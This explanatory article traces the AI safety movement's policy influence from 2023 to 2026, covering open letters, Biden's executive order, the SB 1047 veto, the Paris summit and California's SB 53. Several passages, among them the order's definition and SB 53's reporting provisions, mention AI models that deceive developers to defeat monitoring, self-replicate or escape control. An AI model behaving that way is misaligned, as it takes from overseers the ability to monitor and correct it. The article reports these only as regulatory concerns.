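# Has the AI safety movement lost its policy influence since its 2023 peak?

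## What influence did AI safety advocates have in 2023?

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, advocacy groups, philanthropic funders and officials who want governments to guard against catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They worry about engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks and, at the extreme, AI systems that escape human control and wipe out humanity. Much of the money for the movement's early policy work came from effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to find where donations do the most good. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

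Policy influence can mean three things, and a group may have one without the others. Access is the ability to reach officials or work beside them. Agenda-setting is power over what those officials discuss. Adopted rules, the most demanding test, are laws, orders or binding standards that would not exist without the group's efforts, since governments sometimes move toward what advocates want for their own reasons. In 2023 the movement had a great deal of access and considerable power over the agenda, but its record on adopted rules was weaker than it looked at the time.

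### The letters and the Senate hearing

The year's first big intervention was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the non-profit published on 22 March. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The pause was to be verifiable, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

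The letter also contained longer-term demands, which drew far less attention but fared better. The signatories wanted dedicated regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits, and liability for harm. Within eight months, White House policy included versions of the tracking and watermarking proposals. Policy had moved in the advocates' direction, though the resemblance alone doesn't show that the letter caused the change.

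On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write. Altman proposed three: a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence; safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can replicate itself and escape; and independent audits. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, liked the licensing idea and compared it with the licensing of nuclear power plants. IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed and wanted government to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) was a little more cautious and referred to "licensing or registration requirements".

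The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who backed a new federal agency. This was remarkable support for an idea that had recently been a specialist concern. But it is ambiguous evidence of the movement's influence, because the man making the case ran OpenAI, the leading company in the field, and critics suspected that licences would benefit the company. Fortune (2023) found no immediate sign in its report on the hearing that Congress would write sweeping new rules.

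The plainest attempt at agenda-setting came two weeks later. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), from the San Francisco non-profit Center for AI Safety, presented a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Leaders at Meta did not sign. The organisers made no policy demand. Their announcement post, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, described their hope of bringing the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people in politics can discuss without seeming extreme. They succeeded by that modest standard. Senators were soon asking witnesses about AI and mass death in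 open hearings, and after a September hearing Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul".

### Voluntary pledges and an executive order

The White House first tried persuasion. On 21 July it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight non-binding safety commitments, according to Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The companies promised security testing, protection for model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), watermarks for AI-generated audio and images, and public reports on their systems' capabilities and limits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). A company that broke these promises risked little more than embarrassment. In its fact sheet, *Voluntary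 Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House promised to follow up with an executive order and to pursue bipartisan legislation.

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* tracked 150 requirements in the order, most of which were for federal agencies to write guidelines, study risks or hire staff. Section 4.2, which placed duties directly on companies, mattered most to safety advocates. Biden based those duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

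The duties fell on developers of "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as broad, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. The last example had been the concern most associated with the AI safety movement for years before it appeared in the order.

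Such a definition is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the drafters added a numerical test. Until the Commerce Department replaced it with something better, the duties covered any model trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second and met a condition on networking speed, along with its location and total computing power. A cluster exactly at that limit, running at full capacity, would need a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

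Developers above the line had to give the government, on a continuing basis:

- an account of any training they were doing or planning, and of how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- the ownership and whereabouts of the model's weights, and the security around them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a description of what the company had done to make the model safer.

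The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Until NIST wrote it, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on self-replication. A developer that had run no such tests had nothing to hand over. Section 4.2 of Biden's order required companies to inform the government rather than obtain a licence, as Altman had proposed, and it gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release.

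Other provisions had a different legal basis, emergency powers over foreign cyberattacks. Biden explained his use of these powers to Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*. He told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The companies would not have to report until the department completed its rules.

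The best evidence of the movement's influence on the order concerns the RAND Corporation, a long-established think tank whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in December that RAND staff had shaped parts of the order, and he discussed the findings with Schreckinger (2023) in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. The most detailed account comes from a critic, Senator Ted Cruz, in a letter to RAND on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz cited Politico's finding that RAND personnel supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on section 4, and noted that all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September reappeared in the order. A RAND spokesperson described the help more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.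 Cruz also accused the order of being a censorship scheme, which the text of section 4.2 does not support. Outsiders rarely get more direct evidence of advice becoming policy than the facts he cited, but those facts don't show whether the administration, which already had the companies' pledges, would have written something similar without RAND.

### Bletchley Park and the safety institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened ministers and executives at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. According to a summary by the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade, the signatories acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and committed to cooperate and share information. They accepted no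 limits on what anyone could build. In the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, one advocate graded the wording "maybe B+" and regretted that it did not mention an AI takeover. The advocate thought the list of signatories was very good and hoped for later agreements "with teeth".

The summit's more lasting product was a new kind of public body. Sunak had announced the week before that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists its three functions as testing advanced systems, carrying out basic safety research, and passing information between governments and other bodies. The government wanted the tests ready for the models that companies would release in 2024. In the same week the Biden administration announced an American institute inside NIST. The movement gained capacity as much as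 rules, since governments would now employ people to look for dangerous capabilities. But neither institute had its own statute or could compel a company to submit a model.

### Who paid for the access?

Politico's investigations that autumn mostly examined how the movement had become so close to policymakers. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported in October that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that recruits people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year posts in government. A 1970 law permits such arrangements, and other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, run similar schemes.

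Horizon fellows worked in influential offices. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three chief lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a licensing plan with the Republican Josh Hawley; Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and current or former fellows had posts at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The fellowships were a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending, as the grants Bordelon listed show.

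| Recipient | Grants from Open Philanthropy | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million, then $42 million | before its 2019 launch; 2021 |
| RAND Corporation | $5.5 million for AI risk, $10 million for biosecurity | April and May 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
| First group of Horizon fellows | nearly $3 million | 2022 |

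Critics made two complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the network was drawing Congress's attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and a senior Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, so fellows might be helping to write laws that could benefit their funder's associates.

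The funders rejected both. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Bordelon that the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows" and called the idea of a financial motive misguided. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, denied that the programme pursued particular policies or selected for belief in long-term risks. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 partly undercuts his denial about selection, because it invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed ideological diversity. The fellows left comment to the offices where they worked. Heinrich's office said its fellow worked under senior staff, Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and a Commerce Committee aide recalled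 that theirs worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act.

Raji and Levine disagreed about whether frontier rules would protect the big companies. Raji argued that only a few firms could afford to comply with a licensing regime. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden the firms that build them and leave smaller ones alone. Both can be right, because the effect depends on the rule. A reporting duty that starts at 10²⁶ operations costs a start-up nothing, while a licence to work at the frontier could well keep a newcomer out.

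In December, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called the effective altruist presence in Washington "an epic infiltration". Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that a broad set of experts now recognised the risks and that the foundation did not want to hide real disagreement. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials had been working on AI long before effective altruists "stumbled into" Washington, and that anyone who thought those officials were being duped was wrong.

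The reporting itself gives good reasons to doubt that advocates' money and proximity to policymakers amounted to control over policy. In April 2023 Alstott told contacts that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, but no licensing law followed. Representative Ted Lieu was noncommittal when an advocate pressed him to restrict open-source models. Representative Valerie Foushee called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction", and Vice President Kamala Harris criticised the preoccupation with them in a speech during the Bletchley summit. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, had heard that the newcomers were struggling because they asked for "huge things" where Washington expected modest ones.

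### How solid was the peak?

Some of the movement's success came from facing few organised opponents for most of 2023. By December that was changing. Meta and IBM had launched a consortium to promote open-source AI, and venture capitalists around Marc Andreessen had begun to oppose attempts to slow the technology down.

The legal footing was weaker still. In Washington, only Congress could have made the new duties hard to reverse, and it passed no frontier safety law despite the hearings, the licensing framework and the well-placed fellows. Companies could drop their pledges, governments could close the institutes they had founded, and a president could rescind even the binding part of the executive order. People close to the order's drafting knew this. In April 2024 RAND researchers warned that it "could be overturned by a new president" and urged Congress to consider something more permanent.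 Congress did not act, and a new president rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

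## Why did Tyler Cowen and others conclude that the movement had lost?

The best-known verdict came in May 2024, when Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wrote in his Bloomberg column that the AI safety movement had "died" that month. Donald Trump had not yet won back the presidency, and California's legislature was still debating the bill that became the movement's most famous defeat. Other writers reached similar conclusions later, with more evidence.

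### Cowen's argument

Cowen's claim varied in strength. He opened the column, which The Irish Times reprinted as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more*, by saying the movement was dead, but ended by saying only that its influence "may have waned". On his blog, in *The death of the AI safety movement?*, he wrote that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement, but that safety work would continue in companies and governments.

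Cowen put the peak at March 2023, the month of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. By May 2024, a working group under Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had issued guidance that favoured federal money for AI research and an American lead over China. Cowen thought lawmakers would rather live with the risks of American systems than face Chinese ones with nothing to counter them, and that China's conduct early in the Covid pandemic had strengthened that preference. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also released better products that spring.

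Schumer's guidance is good evidence for Cowen's conclusion. Schumer's three lieutenants on AI all had Horizon fellows, so if access readily led to rules, rules should have appeared here. The product releases are weaker evidence, because they show that companies were competing, which they were already doing in 2023.

Cowen also pointed to record stock markets and to the lack of papers in Science or Nature that modelled the end of the world. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, now forecast only modest economic gains from AI. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to spread the idea of existential risk, had published a more optimistic book. These points concern whether the movement's fears were justified, not whether governments were acting on them.

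Cowen's own remarks on state legislation suggest that the movement had not obviously lost, since it had a bill among those still pending. He called the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures the biggest current obstacle to AI development, and mentioned one in California that he said would require pre-approval for advanced systems. He expected Washington to eventually replace such rules with something less onerous.

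Cowen still thought safety was important. He argued that nobody had worked out the dangers of printing or computing in advance, and that developers would make AI safer by releasing systems and improving them as problems appeared.

Cowen was still pressing the market argument in September 2026, challenging people worried about AI to make predictions that investors could use. The columnist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that these people had mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as "buy Nvidia". They believe that AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor. Yglesias found it "a little embarrassing" that their view was so hard to tell apart from optimism, but his reply weakens the inference from high share prices to low risk.

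On 22 October 2026 Cowen argued that AI could remain lightly regulated for now because later rules might go too far, according to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026). This is a view about when to regulate, and if Cowen expects too much regulation later, he can hardly think that its supporters have lost for good.

### The lobbyists and the governor

Politico offered more direct evidence in the same month as Cowen's column. Its reporter Brendan Bordelon found that industry lobbyists were gaining the advantage in Washington. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign that included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its members told lawmakers that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China.

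Some lawmakers had become less enthusiastic about AI regulation. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI task force, had talked with IBM and its allies for months and called licences for frontier models "the wrong path". His co-chair Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had once said he was "freaked out" by such models, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Lieu's position had changed less than it seemed, because he had also been noncommittal in 2023.

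The next contest was over SB 1047, a California bill from State Senator Scott Wiener. Its main requirement, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised it, was that anyone spending $100 million on a model should write, publish and follow a safety plan. The blog Astral Codex Ten published an openly partisan but unusually detailed account of the campaign, based on information from anonymous supporters. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill with Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit that wanted a public computing cluster for academics.

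Elon Musk, his company xAI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, and Anthropic came to favor it after lawmakers adopted its suggestions. The split among AI companies is evidence against the suspicion, present since Altman's Senate testimony, that the biggest companies wanted frontier rules as a barrier to competitors.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. In a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. The newsletter From the New World, which opposed the bill, claimed that many legislators had become more optimistic about AI within six months of the bill's introduction. That may be true of Obernolte's colleagues in Congress, but most of California's legislators still voted for the bill.

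Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions", whether or not a system operated in a high-risk setting. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Fortune (2024) reported that he had signed 17 other AI bills in the preceding weeks, including ones on election deepfakes and watermarks.

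Supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom's explanation. Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom, who had earlier worried that the bill would have a chilling effect on the industry, now complained that it left small developers alone. Astral Codex Ten could find no group that wanted the bill rejected for going too easy on small models, and looked to the governor's friends for an explanation. The investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021, apparently lobbied against the bill, as did other rich technology investors. Nancy Pelosi opposed it publicly. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* made the same accusation in its title. It is plausible that Newsom was repaying favours, but the evidence is circumstantial, and with 32 big AI companies in his state he had reason to hesitate anyway.

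Astral Codex Ten also looked at how investors reacted to the veto. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance the day before, so if it threatened serious damage to AI companies, its defeat should have raised their shares by about a third of that damage. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq. This test is crude because it covers only four giant companies on a single day, but it probably would have detected a ruinous cost, though not a modest one.

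SB 1047 is in one respect better evidence of influence than Biden's executive order. Advocates sponsored the bill and supplied many of its specifics, whereas their role in the order has to be inferred from similar wording. They won majorities in both chambers of the California legislature and among the public, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

Newsom also agreed in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He appointed advisers to help design a replacement, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had campaigned against the bill while running an AI start-up. Supporters thought he was dismissing their concerns, but a year later he signed a narrower law on frontier models.

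### Trump, Vance and the Paris summit

Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. This was a clear loss for the movement because it ended the reporting duties on frontier developers. It is weaker evidence that the administration had rejected the case for AI safety, since the Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous summer and most of the orders Trump rescinded that day had nothing to do with AI.

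Three weeks later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris (10–11 February 2025), Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He warned against excessive regulation and suggested that the companies asking for safety rules were often incumbents protecting their position.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was advising Trump on AI, called Vance's Paris speech "brilliant", according to Mowshowitz's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. That October, Sacks applied the charge that incumbents seek regulation for their own benefit to Anthropic, accusing it of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Altman's request for licences had given the charge some basis, but the big companies' opposition to SB 1047 counts against it.

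The attacks had not stopped by the autumn of 2026. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) described many social media accounts that portrayed warnings about AI as a paid influence campaign. He argued that industry insiders were amplifying these accounts and that the White House had been receptive. Johnston is a critic of the industry, but if he is right about how much effort went into the attacks, the movement's opponents did not think the movement was finished.

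The Paris declaration was a different kind of setback. According to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*, 58 countries signed it, but it contained nothing concrete about AI risk. It did not even mention the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park.

The British refusal to sign suggests concern for safety, although commentators often cite it and the American refusal as further proof that governments had abandoned the issue. The prime minister's office complained that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", which was close to the safety advocates' own complaint, and some advocates applauded both countries for staying out. Advocates liked the American motive less. Mowshowitz asserted that the US delegation had demanded a text without catastrophic risks, then declined to sign because of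 the language on inclusion.

Few observers disagreed that the Paris summit had moved away from safety. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) contrasted it with the Bletchley Park summit, where safety had been the main subject. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described a turn to "boosterism". MacCarthy (2025) welcomed the change in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. RUSI's other assessment, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, held out hope that interest in safety would recover.

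None came that summer. Lawfare found that a 2025 statement by the G7, a group of rich democracies, focused mainly on concerns about power grids and about people missing out on the technology, and did not mention AI-assisted biological threats. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit.

The summits did have some lasting effect. At Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would detect and handle dangerous capabilities. By the Paris meeting, Mowshowitz reported, every major Western laboratory had one. One of the triggers in Microsoft's framework was training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's rescinded order. The quality varied. xAI admitted in its draft that its plans for testing loss of control were incomplete, and Mowshowitz thought Meta's framework showed disdain for the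 exercise. All the frameworks were voluntary, and a company would face no penalty for ignoring its own.

### Did the safety institutes change more than their names?

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Both announcements sounded like repudiations. In the American one, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

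The British change was mostly one of emphasis. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the institute would no longer deal with bias or free speech and would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. People in the AI safety movement could accept this, since bias had been more a priority for their critics than for them. The institute stayed in the same department, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million international fund for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, which is close to the movement's core concern.

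CAISI changed more, although it remained within NIST and its mandate still included voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. One of its first prominent publications, in September 2025, was a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The testing survived because it served a purpose that the new administration valued, competition with China.

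### What the movement's own post-mortems found

After the Paris summit, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. Advocates explained the technology and added their warnings. This approach's main successes were Rishi Sunak's summit and institute. By 2025 politicians knew more, or thought they did, and anyone could look up whether an expert had supported or opposed SB 1047.

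Leicht thought the movement had nothing to replace that advantage. Voters tell pollsters that they favour safety rules, but they do not rank AI among the issues they care about most. Republicans associated the cause with Biden, yet Democrats barely protested when Trump dismantled Biden's policy, so the movement was seen as partisan without having a party's support. Its proposals also could not pass Congress quietly, as cheap and uncontroversial measures sometimes do, because they looked costly and seemed to endanger the US position in the race with China. This explains the pattern of losses better than Cowen's account does, since politicians would still listen to the movement but lost little by refusing its requests.

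The Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group, held 406 meetings with congressional offices in two years and promoted a federal licensing system with independent audits. It got changes into three draft bills, but its licensing proposal made no progress, and the group closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. Former staff blamed hasty hiring and internal disagreement, as well as funders who preferred research to advocacy. By one of their estimates, the movement employed three AI governance researchers for every advocate. The closure is therefore weak evidence about Congress, but it does suggest that the movement's donors had never built much of a lobby.

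Landau-Taylor (2025) was harsher, arguing in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the activists had only sped up the technology they feared. This complaint differs from Cowen's because, if true, it means the movement had plenty of influence, but in the wrong direction.

After the veto, some of SB 1047's supporters proposed gaining political weight by joining forces with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed the bill, warned in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that the movement could turn into a general campaign against AI. He proposed splitting the bill into smaller measures, such as audits, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. Astral Codex Ten replied that the sponsors had already watered the bill down and that the industry had ignored their concessions. It also noted that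 socialist magazines had covered the bill with surprising sympathy. By 2026 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* was arguing that a broader base might be the only way to win.

Leicht distrusted such coalitions. He advised advocates to avoid "politically poisoned wins", including state bills and alliances with environmentalists against data centres, because opponents would blame the movement for every flaw in the resulting laws. Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, predicted that the movement would win in California within a few years.

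Others hoped that national security would appeal to Republicans where safety had not. One reader who replied to Leicht argued that in an age of rivalry governments will be persuaded only by security, which concerns the harm that others, including an AI beyond anyone's control, might do to us, and not by safety, which is a moral argument about the harm that "we" might do to others. Leicht objected that officials would recognise the same people with the same proposals. He said that adding export controls and secure data centres to the old list had not fooled anyone, and that a real change of label would require advocates to give something up, perhaps their opposition to an arms race. CAISI is a fair example of the bargain he had in mind, because the government kept testing for dangerous capabilities but used the tests in the race with China.

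## Which policy fights have safety advocates won since the SB 1047 veto?

The movement's first clear victory in Washington after the veto was the defeat of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which congressional Republicans had added to their budget bill in 2025. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Biden's order was gone and Congress had passed no frontier AI law, so state legislation was the main way American advocates could still win binding rules.

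By late June, Republican governors and state senators were speaking out against the proposed moratorium. On Sunday 29 June, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had doubts about the moratorium, agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz. It would last five years and exempt state rules on child safety and on AI copies of performers' likenesses. On Monday, Shakeel Hashim, who writes the AI policy newsletter Transformer, posted that the safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight". Less than a day later, Blackburn had abandoned the deal and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

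Hashim's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, published in Transformer that Friday, recounts the episode. On Sunday night LawAI, a legal research group, had published an analysis suggesting that the compromise might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups showed it to Senate leaders on Monday. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist, were reportedly calling Blackburn's office. Davis also claims he urged Trump not to endorse the measure. Cruz backed the amendment when he saw that he was losing, so the lopsided vote greatly overstates how many senators firmly objected.

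Hashim gave "a lot of credit" to safety groups, naming LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, and thought that without them Blackburn might have kept to the deal. But he called the result a victory for opponents of the tech industry more than for AI safety. Many of the groups in the coalition cared mainly about harm to children and other immediate harms, and he bet that a moratorium confined to laws like SB 1047 would have passed. Nobody can test that bet, but Blackburn's conduct supports it. She had accepted a deal that would have blocked frontier safety laws for five years, and withdrew only after advocates told her that it might also block the laws she wanted.

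### Allies on the populist right

The fight introduced many safety advocates to a part of Trump's coalition that distrusts big technology companies. Blackburn wanted protection for children and musicians, and had hoped the compromise would help her Kids Online Safety Act. Josh Hawley of Missouri was closer to the safety movement in what he wanted. He had worked on a licensing plan with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2023, and in September 2025 the two proposed that developers put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before releasing them.

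Humans First, a campaign group, tried to turn this sympathy into a cross-party organisation. In March 2026 it brought together Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon's, and Jeremy Ornstein, who became known through the left-wing Sunrise Movement, at a meeting in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, an organiser of the 6 January 2021 rally near the White House. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the left and the right "operate in completely different ways" (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026).

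In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. This is close to the licensing Sam Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023, and goes further than any state law the movement has won. The signatories' reasons often differed from the movement's. Kremer talked about chatbots that manipulate children, and about billionaires who had "deplatformed" Trump and now wanted to do as they liked with AI.

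Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Open Philanthropy. Those origins led some of Trump's supporters to suspect an "astroturf" campaign, one that passes off rich donors' wishes as a popular cause. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, wrote that activists can "change the wrapper on a product" but not the ideology of a movement. Anton Leicht had warned in 2025 that officials would see through this kind of relabelling. Kremer replied that Dustin Moskovitz had not funded the center for several years, and that the group had become independent before she joined.

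Kremer may be right about the money, but given the history, Humans First still shouldn't count as wholly separate support for the movement's ideas. Bannon is a different case because he was lobbying Blackburn the summer before Humans First held its church-hall meeting.

### What California and New York enacted

Newsom signed SB 53, Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the act, and both he and Wiener were running for Congress by then.

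This side-by-side comparison with the vetoed bill draws on the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the archived statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and two legal comparisons, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Pillsbury (2024) describes the penalties in SB 1047.

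| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or spending over $10 million to fine-tune one on a large scale | Those training a model with over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds, but only for models developed, deployed or operated in New York; universities exempt |
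| What they publish | A safety protocol, with redactions | A safety framework (large developers) and a report with each new model | Nearly identical to SB 53 |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None required | None required |
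| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None, but large developers must follow their own framework | Same as SB 53 |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

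Wiener's biggest concession was to let developers set their own safety standards. SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to take reasonable care against mass casualties or comparable disasters, and a court could have decided that a company's precautions fell short. Under SB 53, a large developer describes its own approach to ten subjects, including how it recognises dangerous capabilities, protects model weights and manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. It must then do what it has described, so a company that makes only minimal commitments can comply by keeping them.

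The maximum fines also shrank. SB 1047's main definition covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least about $10 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

SB 53 kept the movement's central concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Developers must report a model that deceives them to defeat their monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. They must report other losses of control only if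 someone is hurt or killed, or if a catastrophe happens.

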